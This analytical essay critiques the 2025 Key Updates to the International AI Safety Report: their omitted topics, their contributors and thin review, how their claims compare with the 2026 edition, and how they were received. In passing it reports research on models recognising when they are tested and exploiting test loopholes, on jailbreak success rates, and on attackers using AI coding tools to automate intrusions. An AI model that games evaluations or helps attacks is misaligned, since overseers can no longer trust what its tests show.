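The op-ed also has figures that are missing from the update. The leading score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. The share of known software flaws that leading models could exploit in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22. These software figures are more concrete signs of growing cyber risk than most of the figures in the update. It is odd that policymakers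 had to find them in an opinion piece, which the Expert Advisory Panel presumably did not review.

### Topics that neither update covered

Both updates omit five topics that had their own sections in the January 2025 edition: bias, the gap between countries in AI research and development, market concentration, environmental harm, and copyright. Neither has an equivalent of that edition's section on the capabilities to expect in the coming years, although the First Update includes a few forecasts by others.

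The updates cover some topics only briefly. The Second Key Update has a short passage on how tools for tracking AI models could threaten privacy. It mentions harmful fake images mainly in connection with open-weight models, which offenders have modified to create child sexual abuse material. The First Key Update addresses the manipulation of public opinion in one sentence of its introduction, where it says that AI systems are getting better at influencing people's beliefs and decisions. It gives no reference for this claim and has no section on the subject.

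The First Key Update says that it selected risks with significant new evidence, but it does not say what was found on the others. A reader cannot tell whether copyright, for example, was reviewed and nothing new was found, or was never reviewed. One line per omitted topic would have settled this. Some of the omitted topics also fall outside the narrower scope of the 2026 edition, so their omission may reflect a decision about the whole series.

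The omission of environmental effects is the hardest to justify. In his January note, Bengio had listed energy use among the issues that o3's results might have implications for. The First Key Update reports as its main finding that developers improved their models partly by using more computing power for each answer, but does not mention how much electricity this takes.

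## Who wrote and reviewed the updates

The 2024 rules give the Chair the final word on scope, so leaving out copyright, bias and environmental harm was formally his decision. Other people could still have objected, and readers can estimate how many from the writers, advisers and reviewers named at the start of each publication. These lists are good evidence of who took part, since anyone credited by mistake would probably complain, but they don't show whether someone rewrote a section or only skimmed a draft.

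### The contributor lists compared

The table counts the names in all four publications. "Writers" includes lead writers, and "civil society" means think tanks, charities, research institutes and similar bodies.

| | January 2025 edition | First Key Update | Second Key Update | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 30 | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 32 | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 30 countries and 3 organisations, with members' names | 30 and 3, without names | 30 and 3, without names | 29 and 3, without names |
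| Civil society reviewers | 19 | none | none | 30 |
| Industry reviewers | 14 | none | none | 18 |
| Others thanked for comments | 6 people and 1 organisation | 5 people | 3 people | 71 people |
| Ministers signing a foreword | 2 | none | none | 2 |

The 33 writers of the 2026 edition do not include Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who are listed as Advisers to the Chair. Both updates list them in the writing group with the label "Interim Lead 2026". Without them, the updates had 16 and 11 writers.

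All of those writers also worked on the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 for that edition. The nine leads and core writers worked on both updates while preparing the much longer 2026 text. Seven members of the writing group joined them for the First Key Update and two others for the Second. The remaining 15 worked only on the full edition. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the Chair, credits the October update to "the team behind the report".

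The extra writers seem to have been chosen to suit each update's subject. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, joined for the update that discussed models recognising when they are being tested. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined for the update on safeguards. The organisers have not published who drafted which section, though.

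The Second Key Update had 13 writers for 28 pages, or about one for every two pages. The First had slightly more writers per page, while the 2026 edition, with 33 writers, had one for nearly every five pages. The updates were therefore probably not short of writers.

Every writer of the updates whose institution appears on the contributor pages worked in Europe or North America, whereas the January 2025 team had included Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Ng returned for the 2026 edition. For views from other regions, the updates depended on the Panel and a few of the Senior Advisers, such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil.

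The Senior Advisers were the most stable group. The January 2025 edition had 32 of them. Nine had left by October, and the remaining 23 advised on both updates. The 2026 edition kept all 23 and added Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University.

The January 2025 edition names all 33 members of the Panel, but the updates only link to a web page listing the Panel "to the 2026 International AI Safety Report". In the list that the UK government updated in July 2025, 27 of the 33 seats had the same member as in January, four had a new member, and two were vacant. Australia's Department of Industry names Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, as the country's representative for both updates, so Australia had presumably filled its seat by October. The July list also includes a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, which suggests that the United States was among the 30 countries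 in the updates. The linked page can change, so it may no longer show the Panel that commented in the autumn of 2025.

### How the 2026 edition went through review

According to the 2026 edition, the review began with outside experts on each subject reading early drafts. These experts are probably the 71 "informal reviewers" in the acknowledgements, although Bengio and colleagues do not say so explicitly. The 71 include the economist David Autor and many researchers on AI policy and safety.

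The writers then prepared a consolidated draft for review by the Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. It is unclear from the account whether the three groups read it at the same time. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair then considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". The reviewers have no veto, so they may not all have agreed with the final text.

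The industry list has 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both updates and the full edition discuss those three companies' safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI was not among the 14 companies on the January 2025 list. Eight of the 12 companies that METR counted as having safety frameworks reviewed the 2026 edition. They could correct mistakes about their own policies and could also push for more favorable descriptions of them, but the published record doesn't show whether they did either.

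The civil society list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Five of the 30 organisations on it had a staff member or affiliate on the 2026 writing team: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Carnegie Endowment. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and a colleague can still be a severe critic, but it means that the 48 organisations and 71 individuals were not all independent reviewers.

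### What the updates disclose about their own review

The First Key Update thanks Jean-Stanislas Denain, Marius Hobbhahn, José Hernández-Orallo, Vera Liao and Ray Perrault for "support, comments and feedback". The Second thanks Markus Anderljung, Tobin South and Leo Schwinn in the same words. Neither update gives their affiliations or shows whether they read a whole draft or answered a question or two. All eight were later listed as informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. South had also helped write the January 2025 edition, so he was not really an outsider.

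The Key Updates had far fewer outside reviewers per page than the 2026 edition of the report. Counting each organisation as one reviewer, the 2026 edition had about three for every four pages, the First Key Update about one for every six, and the Second about one for every nine.

The updates probably skipped the round of review by companies and civil society organisations, and the early reading by subject experts probably shrank to a handful of people. The organisers thanked individual commenters and even the people who helped with citations and copyediting, so they would presumably have thanked organisations too, though some may have commented without credit.

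The Panel and the Senior Advisers remained, at least formally. The contributor pages list the Panel as giving "technical feedback only" and describe no role for the Senior Advisers. Under the 2024 rules, the Senior Advisers give the writers "direction, advice, and support", and everyone the Chair appoints shares credit for the result. Geoffrey Hinton's name in an update therefore shows that he accepted some credit for it, but not whether he read it.

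The pages also do not show how long reviewers had, how many drafts they saw, which Panel members replied, whether the Panel met, or how the writers answered objections. The contributor pages of the full editions omit these details too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose example the UK government cited in 2024, publishes its drafts along with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The Report's organisers have not published a similar archive, which would answer most of these questions.

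The published procedures do not supply the missing information either, because the log on the UK government's page for them shows no revision since the first report. When the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) stated that the edition followed principles and procedures agreed by the Chair and the Panel. The contributor pages of the two updates include no similar statement.

The UK government's 2024 document limits some of its rules to the first report, including those on the organisation of the work, the Panel's meetings and the handling of disputes. The general principles come before the sentence that sets this limit, so it does not apply to them. One of these principles is that the process should be "open and publicly known". The Key Updates fit that principle poorly, since nobody outside the project can describe how their review worked.

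### "More than 100 experts"

In their press release for the First Key Update, distributed by PR Newswire, the organisers wrote that the Report "involves more than 100 international experts" and described it as "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts". Only 18 people wrote the update, but a reader could easily conclude from these descriptions that 100 did.

The organisers' count of 96 experts for the January 2025 edition is the sum of the Chair, 30 writers, 32 Senior Advisers and 33 Panel members. If every Panel seat was occupied, counting the same groups gives 75 for the First Key Update and 70 for the Second. Adding the five commenters, the Secretariat's staff and the two people who helped with citations and copyediting brings the First Key Update's total to only 96.

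More than 100 experts have been involved in the Report series as a whole, though no single publication had that many authors. The First Key Update had 18 writers, 11 of whom had not contributed to the January edition, which brings the total across the two publications to at least 107 people.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues refer to more than 100 experts, but the same sum gives 90, or 92 with the two Advisers to the Chair. They must have also counted some of the reviewers or staff, or the Panel must have had more members than the 32 countries and organisations that the edition lists. Either way, the change from 96 to "over 100" is not evidence that the group of contributors grew.

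### "Backed by over 30 countries"

At the top of the October release, the organisers said that countries and international organisations backed the Report. At the end, they attributed the backing to an advisory panel nominated by those countries and organisations, which is closer to what appears on the contributor pages.

The PR Newswire release for the February 2026 edition opens with the more careful wording, describing the Report as backed by a Panel "with nominees from" more than 30 countries and organisations. Nobody has explained why the organisers moved this wording to the top.

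The disclaimers also changed. The First Key Update, in October, added a line limiting the Panel to technical feedback, which the January 2025 edition did not have and later texts kept. Perhaps some governments wanted more distance from texts that came out quickly, or perhaps the organisers were only tidying up. The other disclaimer became softer. In the January edition and the First Key Update, the text "does not represent" the views of the Chair, the contributors or the supporting governments. From the Second Key Update onwards, it "does not necessarily represent" them. The later wording makes more sense, because the Chair has final authority over every sentence and it would be strange if the text did not represent his views at all.

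The updates have forewords only from Bengio and none from ministers, which is perhaps a better guide to government involvement than any of this wording. Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK signed a joint foreword to the first full edition, and Kanishka Narayan of the UK and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India each wrote one for the second. Full editions appear just before a summit, when ministers have a reason to sign, so the difference probably reflects timing more than any doubt about the text. Still, a news story that described an update as backed by 30 countries credited governments with support that no minister had expressed in that update.

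### The four Australian contributors

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names four Australian civil society and industry contributors: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. The department's page for the Second Key Update names the same four, but none of them appears in either update. If the department is right, the updates had a wider review than their acknowledgements show.

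More likely, somebody copied the names from the page for another publication. All four organisations are among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, and Australia's Department of Industry lists exactly these four on its page for that edition. Its page for the January 2025 edition lists a different set, which matches that edition's reviewers and omits Good Ancestors Policy. The department last revised all four pages on 1 June 2026, four months after the 2026 edition came out.

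The pages contain other errors. The page for the 2026 edition gives its publication date as February 2025. The page for the Second Key Update gives 12 as the number of companies that published safety frameworks in 2025, but in the update 12 is the total for all years. The page's claim is much closer to the 2026 edition, in which Bengio and colleagues write that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. This suggests that whoever revised the page had the later text in mind.

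The four organisations may have commented on drafts of the 2026 edition while the team was finishing the updates, and the department may have seen it all as one exercise. That would be understandable, since one team wrote all three texts within a few months.

### What a lighter review costs and saves

More reviewers would probably have caught some of the mistakes in the updates. A company would have had reason to question how the Highlights described prompt injection. METR did not review the 2026 edition as an organisation, but a reader who knew its work might have noticed the misplaced citation of its forecasting study.

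A long list of reviewers does not guarantee careful checking. China had a seat on the Panel, and two Tsinghua professors were Senior Advisers, but the wrong reference for China's framework still got through. The January 2025 edition still had a duplicate in its references after 33 organisations reviewed it. Reviewers mostly read the argument and leave the references to the authors, so careful checking by two or three people would probably improve the citations more than review by another 40 organisations.

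Wider review matters more for emphasis and omissions. Several civil society organisations that reviewed both full editions, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, work on the social effects of AI. If they had seen a draft of the First Key Update, they might well have asked why it did not mention the electricity that reasoning models use or list the topics it left out. The writers could have declined to add anything, but they would have had to consider it. The nearest substitute for these reviewers was the Senior Advisers, a broad group that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. There is no public record of whether any of them raised the point.

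Despite these losses, forgoing a full review saved the organisers time. Collecting comments from dozens of organisations takes weeks, and the writers then have to sort through them. The second update came out less than six weeks after the first, and the same nine people also had to write the core of the 2026 edition. With a full review, the first update might have been delayed until near the end of 2025, too late to be much use as an interim update before the February report.

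Without industry review, companies also had less chance to influence the text before publication. This gain is limited because about a quarter of the references in the updates come from AI companies, which still influenced what readers learn by supplying evidence. The updates included the companies' accounts of their own tests, and no one in civil society had a formal chance to question them.

The updates also meant more work for the advisers who stayed. Within about half a year, the same 23 Senior Advisers and the Panel had to consider two updates and a consolidated draft of the full edition. If they had a fixed amount of time for the Report, each text probably got less of it, which a list of names would not show.

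Later review made up for some of this. Any claims that the team carried over from an update into the 2026 edition went through the longer review, whose readers included the eight earlier commenters. But this came too late for an official who used the October update in November. The official also had no way of knowing that fewer people had checked it than the January edition, because the title, cover and list of famous advisers were much the same.

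Labeling the updates as preliminary could have solved this problem easily. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the panel's working groups publish short reports as preliminary drafts as soon as they approve them, and as final reports after consulting a wider committee of experts. Readers would get the information early and know how far to trust it. But officials may wait for the final version, or may never notice that it replaced the draft. The Key Updates came out as finished texts, which made them easier to cite.

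A few expert readers are probably enough for most of the capabilities material in the First Key Update, because anyone can compare a benchmark score with its source. The lighter review matters more for the section on biological weapons, whose central claim rests on company sources alone. Biosecurity specialists with no stake in those companies could have told the writers how much weight the claim deserved, and consulting them would have been worth a delay of a few weeks. Such specialists may have contributed, since one of the 18 writers, Nicole Wheeler, worked at a UK government research agency and some advisers may know the field, but the acknowledgements do not show it.

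## What the February 2026 edition kept and changed

The February 2026 edition covers many of the same topics as the Key Updates and went through a wider review, which the updates probably did not. Comparing the two is therefore the best available test of whether the updates' claims survive that review. If specialists or companies had shown a claim to be wrong, it should have been corrected or removed in the February edition.

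The test is only partial, because largely the same people wrote all three texts. When the edition repeats a claim from an update, mostly the same writers are restating their own view. Claims may have changed because a reviewer objected, newer evidence appeared or the writers wanted a clearer sentence. The organisers have published no drafts or comments that would show which.

### Ten claims compared

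The table compares ten claims from the updates with the matching passages in the 2026 edition. "Reworded" means that the 2026 edition presents similar evidence differently, "qualified" means that it adds a caveat, and "extended" means that it adds evidence or strengthens the claim.

| Subject | Key Update, autumn 2025 | Edition of February 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of coding tasks | First: "50% success rate" on tasks of "over two hours" | "reliably complete some tasks" of "about half an hour" | Reworded |
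| Mathematical Olympiad | First: "solving five out of six problems under competition-like conditions" | The same words | Kept |
| Source of the year's gains | First: "new training techniques have driven significant improvements" | Adds that "more computing power for initial training" still helps | Qualified |
| Two prominent test scores | First: "over 60%" on SWE-bench Verified, "about 26%" on Humanity's Last Exam | Neither figure in the chapter on capabilities | Dropped |
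| Extra safeguards on new models | First: "as a precautionary measure" | Testing "could not rule out the possibility" of helping novices | Kept |
| Jobs | First: "headline figures for jobs and wages have changed little" | Adds "declining employment for early-career workers" | Extended |
| Models that notice tests | First: "small number of studies" | "It has become more common" | Extended |
| Flaws found in the DARPA contest | First: "77% of synthetic software vulnerabilities" | "77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software" | Reworded |
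| Attacks on safeguards | Second: succeed "around half of the time when given 10 attempts" | Executive summary: "users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs" | Reworded |
| Company safety frameworks | Second: number "more than doubled in 2025" | "12 companies published or updated" them in 2025 | Reworded |

The February 2026 edition reversed none of the ten claims. This is mildly reassuring about the updates, because the 2026 reviewers included companies with an interest in correcting statements about their own products.

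The February edition improves on the October update by stating on its opening page that larger initial training runs still matter. The October Highlights mentioned only new training techniques as the source of the gains, and the caveat about larger runs came several pages later. Bengio and colleagues also now describe the systems that won gold at the Olympiad as specialised for mathematics, and one of them, from OpenAI, as experimental and unreleased. A medal won by a specialised system is weaker evidence of what general-purpose AI can do, so readers of the October update, which lacked these details, could easily have read too much into the result.

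The two dropped scores were among the update's most quotable figures. The capabilities chapter instead gives scores of over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations, over 80% on graduate-level science questions and about 25% for GPT-5 on FrontierMath. SWE-bench Verified appears only as a line in a chart. The February edition also leaves out the update's estimate of how much text from that benchmark the models had memorised, and warns more generally that most developers do not track or disclose contamination. It does not explain why the two scores were dropped. They may have looked dated by February, or reviewers may have distrusted the tests, but the omission is not evidence for either explanation.

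The edition is less precise than the update about company frameworks. Bengio and colleagues had counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, over half of them new in 2025. The edition says that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025, and its table lists the same 12 companies. The claim holds only if every company with an older framework revised it that year, or if other companies make up the number. The chapter mentions only "several developers" who updated theirs. The table is far more useful than the update's footnote of names, because it shows which risks each company covers and what it promises to do. Meta, for instance, commits not to release a model in its "high" risk tier and to stop developing one in its "critical" tier.

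### Two hours or half an hour

The First Key Update's two-hour figure and the half-hour figure on the 2026 edition's opening page are task lengths at different success rates. According to the edition's capabilities chapter, the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes, so "reliably" on the opening page means an 80% success rate. The edition also reports that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of two and a half hours succeeds less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks.

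For a policymaker, the choice of success rate depends on what happens when the system fails. The 50% figure is the better guide where a failure costs little and the user can easily recognise a success. Someone searching for a way into a computer network can simply try again. If three attempts at a task were independent, each with a 50% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.5)^3=0.875.$$

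A model may keep making the same mistake, so repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent, but the 80% figure would still understate what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

The 80% figure is more relevant to an official who wants to know whether offices can hand work over to AI. Even then it is a low standard. If a job consists of five half-hour tasks, all of which must succeed, an 80% success rate on each gives

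$$0.8^5\approx 0.33,$$

so the whole job would come out right about one time in three. The writers know this. In the section on capabilities by 2030 they state that 80% probably falls below what many professional settings would require of a system working alone. "Reliably" was therefore a poor word for the opening page, and the plain percentage that the update used would have served readers better.

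The two pairs of figures also suggest different speeds. Within a year, the update's horizon grew nearly sevenfold and the opening page's at least threefold. The edition mostly relies on the longer trend, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, while the update's figures imply a doubling every four to five months. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 35, and doubling every four and a half months multiplies it by 256. A government planning for 2029 would want to know which rate to use. Neither text addresses this, although both use the same organisation's measurements.

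The edition also has internal inconsistencies that review did not fix. It gives the 50% horizon as "just over two hours" in one section and 2.5 hours in another, and the 80% horizon as 25 minutes, 30 minutes or 20–30 minutes in different places. The differences are small and may come from different models, but readers have to work out that the figures describe the same measure.

### Stronger evidence and a new mistake

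The claims about jobs and about models that notice tests both became more concerning. In October there was one study of falling employment among young workers in jobs that use AI heavily. By February there were several, along with a British finding that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. National studies from the United States and Denmark still found no effect on overall employment. The change in the jobs claim seems to reflect new evidence, and the October claim was a fair summary of the evidence available then.

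The change on testing is harder to judge. The October Highlights, which were only lightly reviewed, warned that the evidence came mainly from laboratories and that nobody knew what it implied for real use. The February opening page was fully reviewed but is less careful. It omits this warning and states that models now more commonly tell tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities. The chapter on loss of control gives supporting evidence, including written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 considered whether it was taking a test, but it also notes that current systems do not consistently show the relevant abilities in deployment.

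The February text is better on biological risk. Its central claim, which rested on company sources alone in the First Key Update, now has seven sources, two of them without an asterisk. It also reports that earlier experiments comparing people who had AI help with people who had only the internet found small effects or none, while a newer one found that AI helped substantially. Anthropic reported the newer experiment in the same document that explains its extra safeguards, so the strongest evidence still depends on a developer.

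A box in the same section explains why this is hard to fix. Testing AI help with an actual weapon could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Neither update included this explanation, which would have helped officials understand why the evidence was "limited and contested".

The executive summary of the 2026 edition describes the DARPA contest result less accurately than the Key Updates did. The contest's organisers planted flaws in real software, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues correctly called them "synthetic". The executive summary says an AI agent found 77% of the flaws "present in real software", which a reader will take to mean flaws that programmers had left by accident. Nobody could calculate that percentage, because nobody knows how many accidental flaws a large program contains. The body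 of the cyber section correctly says that the 77% refers to flaws the organisers introduced.

The opening box of that section adds that the result placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. This also conflicts with the body, where all the finalists in the DARPA contest used AI systems. The box appears to merge two competitions. The summaries also omit the share of flaws that the system patched, 61%, so the remaining figure covers only the half of the result that would worry a defender. Both mistakes are in the parts that busy officials read, and a review by dozens of organisations did not correct them.

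### The page that replaces an update

Before the executive summary, the 2026 edition has a one-page list called "Key developments since the 2025 Report". The list covers four of the five subjects in the First Key Update's Highlights: training methods, capabilities, extra safeguards and models that notice when they are being tested. The fifth, jobs, appears in the executive summary instead. Of the six subjects in the Second Key Update's Highlights, the list covers only company frameworks. It omits layered defences, prompt injection, open-weight models, poisoned training data and watermarks.

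The page also covers AI adoption, which the updates barely discussed. At least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

Each section of the edition has its own short passage of updates too, and nearly all of these start from January 2025. The writers do not mention the Key Updates in the forewords, the description of the series, the executive summary or the introduction. When they cite earlier work from the series, for example on loss of control, they cite the January 2025 edition. They reuse the Second Key Update's diagram of layered defences with an almost identical caption, but credit it to the 2026 edition. (In November the caption described current techniques as "all flawed", and in February they merely "have flaws".)

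The 2026 edition reuses material from the updates, as is normal, but does not separate what changed after the autumn from what changed before it. This is a problem only for people who read the updates. In the First Key Update, published in October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems were still weak at carrying out a full cyber attack without human guidance. In November, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a real intrusion, with people intervening only at critical points. The edition describes the incident, but its opening page mentions only growing evidence of AI in real attacks since January. An official who had prepared a briefing from the First Key Update would have to compare the texts line by line to find that this part needed revising.

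### A narrower subject

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that the team had narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that a careful review adds most where the evidence is most uncertain, as it is for these risks, and that a narrower Report would complement other work, such as that of the UN panel he also co-chairs. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics that the January 2025 edition covered and this one does not.

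The updates had already left out most of these topics, so in retrospect they look like early instalments of the narrower Report, although the organisers had not yet announced the change in scope.

The boundary is not strict. The February 2026 edition kept labour markets, although job loss from automation is not limited to frontier AI. It also gave influence and manipulation their own section, whereas the First Key Update had covered them in one unreferenced sentence. According to that section, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but real-world manipulation with AI is not yet widespread.

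The February 2026 edition returns to electricity, this time as a possible limit on AI's growth. It projects that by 2030 the largest training runs will need 4–16 gigawatts, enough to power millions of American homes, and gives a median expert forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by then. It concludes that energy will probably not stop AI's growth this decade. The edition does not discuss the resulting emissions, so readers who want to know about environmental harm still need the January 2025 edition.

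### Societal resilience

Bengio and colleagues kept their promise to cover societal resilience, the last of their four layers of defence, in the 2026 edition. The section on resilience is eight pages long, compared with 12 pages on technical safeguards. They write in the executive summary that the other measures will probably fail to prevent some incidents, so societies need ways to absorb them. They suggest stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats.

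The Second Key Update had included detection tools in the monitoring layer, so the line between the two layers had become less clear. More importantly, the February 2026 edition now states, in its section on risk management, that layered defences mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as job losses. The November update gave no indication of this exception.

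## How governments, the press and researchers received the updates

Few people have left public evidence of reading the updates. The strongest sign of use would be a government document that cited an update as a reason for a decision. A news story is good evidence of interest, because a reporter chose the subject and an editor accepted it. Scholarly citations are slightly weaker evidence, since researchers often cite reviews in passing, and a comment from one expert shows only that one expert read the text. A reprinted press release is almost worthless as evidence about readers, because the organisers wrote it and arranged its distribution.

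### Press coverage

No reporter at a large news outlet is known to have written a story about either update in October or November 2025, though small or non-English outlets may have published one.

The organisers' own press releases spread more widely. The Australian news agency AAP published PR Newswire's October and November releases in the press release section of its site, and a release service run by the Japanese agency Kyodo also carried both. All four pages repeat the organisers' claims about more than 100 experts and over 30 backers. They look rather like news stories in search results, so a quick count would overstate the news coverage.

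Transformer came closest to covering the updates independently, but in October it published an op-ed by the organisers, and it mentioned the October update only in passing when it interviewed Bengio about the 2026 edition.

The full editions received much more press coverage than the Key Updates. The Guardian, Sky News and Computer Weekly all covered the first edition within about a week of its publication, and TIME covered the second on the day it came out. Smaller outlets covered them too. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* introduced the second edition to general readers as part of "an annual survey". The Canadian technology news site BetaKit added its own reporting. Its article *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* also described a PwC Canada study, released the day before, in which 72%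 of Canadian organisations called AI a top priority and 36% had no dedicated function for governing it.

Reporters had good reasons to prefer the full editions. Those had a summit and ministers behind them, unlike the updates, and the second also had a political story, with TIME's headline about the United States withholding its support. The Report's own rules limited the updates to findings that other people had already published, and newspapers had covered some of these when they were new, such as the Olympiad medals in July. An editor who turned down the October update may have judged only that it was not news, without deciding whether it was useful to officials.

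Bengio is also easier for journalists to write about than the report he chairs. In the 2026 interview he told Transformer that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging behind. His example was an attack in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The First Key Update had avoided predicting whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. The updates were shorter than a full edition but no blunter, and a careful summary of mixed evidence gives reporters little to quote.

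### Official use

Australia's Department of Industry and DFKI are two public institutions known to have publicised the updates. Each notice names the country's member of the Panel, and members are supposed to promote the findings at home, so the notices show that the project's distribution system worked in at least two places. They are much weaker evidence that officials sought an update because they needed one.

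The notices also differed in how closely they followed the findings. The First Key Update was cautious about whether models recognise tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources kept that caution, writing that some research shows systems "may be able to" detect an evaluation. DFKI's *First key update to the AI Safety Report* dropped it, saying that models are becoming increasingly adept at noticing when they are being evaluated. That is a stronger claim than Bengio and colleagues made in October, although they came close to it in February.

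The German notice, from DFKI, explained the year's gains more carefully than the update's Highlights did. The Highlights mentioned only new training techniques, while DFKI also credited larger models and extra computing power, probably because the notice's author had read further into the update.

Australia's Department of Industry added its own conclusion to its summary of each update. It took the First Key Update as pointing to a need for more work on governing AI in a way that protects people and business while keeping the benefits. It concluded from the Second that the world needs further research and practical solutions on risk management. The Report is not allowed to make recommendations, so a government that wants one has to supply its own. The department's conclusions are so general that almost any government could agree with them, and it did not connect them to a law, a budget or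 a programme.

No known government decision can be traced to either update. The nearest case in the series concerns the first full edition, and it is doubtful. On the day that edition was published, Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*, reported for the Canadian business publication The Logic that the research wing of Canada's new AI Safety Institute would focus on making AI more trustworthy. The line under the headline calls this a response to the report, but Hemmadi's opening sentence only mentions the two events together. The institute is unlikely to have chosen its research focus that same day. It had either seen the text early, which is possible because Canada's Chief Science Advisor was on the Panel, or had already planned the work and used the report to explain it.

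Unpublicised citations of the updates are most likely to be in parliamentary inquiries, regulators' consultations, and EU and UN papers, but only a systematic search of those documents could show whether officials cited the updates there. There are probably few, because the 2026 edition appeared 111 days after the First Key Update and only 70 days after the Second. A committee that began drafting in November could well have published after February, when its staff would naturally have cited the newer and longer edition.

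### Scholarly use

The organisers made the updates easy for researchers to find by posting each one as a preprint, filed under research on computers and society, on the day the UK government published it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists the preprint of the Second Key Update in its repository. Such repositories mostly collect work by an institution's own staff and affiliates, so the listing is better evidence of who contributed to the update than of who read it.

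Citations of the updates are hard to count because the usual short style shortens the January 2025 edition, both updates and the Transformer op-ed to "Bengio et al., 2025". Each update also exists in several versions, which databases may count separately or combine. The preprint of the UK government's Second Key Update lists Senior Advisers such as Daron Acemoglu as authors, after Bengio and the 13 writers. A reader who found the paper on Acemoglu's publication list would assume that he had helped write it.

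A researcher who followed the 2026 edition's references to earlier work in the series would also not learn that the updates existed.

One update was also reprinted in the journal *SuperIntelligence* (volume 2, issue 4). The text may not have been reviewed again, because the journal's *Submissions* page lets authors opt out of peer review by ticking a box. Authors who want review must confirm that the work has not been published before, except as a preprint or technical report. An update in the UK government's research series might count as a technical report, so it may have been eligible. Review could have done little to improve the text, since governments already had the final version. The reprint made another version available to readers and citation databases.

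### Expert comment and criticism

Expert comment on the updates is scarce, and the clearest examples of outside experts discussing the Report in detail concern its full editions. Lawyers at Covington summarized the 2026 edition at length on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, and recommended the edition to companies' legal and product teams. They covered safety frameworks, layered safeguards, watermarks and open-weight models, the main subjects of the Second Key Update ten weeks earlier, but did not mention that update.

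The lawyers' summary is less exact than the November update about attacks on safeguards. The lawyers wrote only that attackers succeed "at a moderately high rate", while the update gave a figure of about half the time within ten attempts, which a company's lawyer could have raised with an engineer. They also described the 2026 edition as written by over 100 AI experts, repeating the organisers' generous count of authors.

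The known criticism is also about the Report as a whole. In *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of 41 slides prepared at Victoria University of Wellington, Alistair Knott said that the first full edition was meant to inform discussion at the Paris summit, and added, "As we saw, that didn't happen!" He was complaining about the summit more than about the text.

The organisers wrote the first full edition for the Paris summit and delivered it on time, but Knott thought the summit took little notice of it. The updates had no meeting of their own where delegates could raise them. A year after Paris, the lawyers at Inside Privacy expected the second edition to inform the summit in India and serve as a reference for coming regulation, but they did not name any regulation that would use it.

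The American decision to stay out of the 2026 edition hurt the Report's standing more than anything Knott wrote. But like Knott's writing, the decision concerned the series rather than the updates in particular, and it apparently came after them.

Nobody is known to have published a detailed criticism of the updates, so the organisers have had nothing specific to answer in public. They may have received objections privately, perhaps in the consultation that preceded the 2026 edition's narrower scope. Readers could have made obvious complaints, such as the omission of electricity, the Highlights' loose wording on prompt injection, or the lack of any account of the review. Many attentive readers would probably have raised at least one of these, so the lack of published criticism is slight evidence that the updates had few such readers outside the project.

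### Reading the silence

Thin press coverage is better evidence of low public interest than of low interest among officials. The organisers distributed press releases internationally and wrote an op-ed, so they evidently wanted some public attention, but they seem to have received little.

Officials are harder to judge, since they can use a report without leaving any public trace. A civil servant might copy the figures on attacks into a confidential briefing, or read the page on company frameworks before meeting one of the companies. Suppose that one in ten officials who relied on an update later cited it in a public document. If ten officials had relied on it and each decided independently, the chance that none of them cited it would be

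$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

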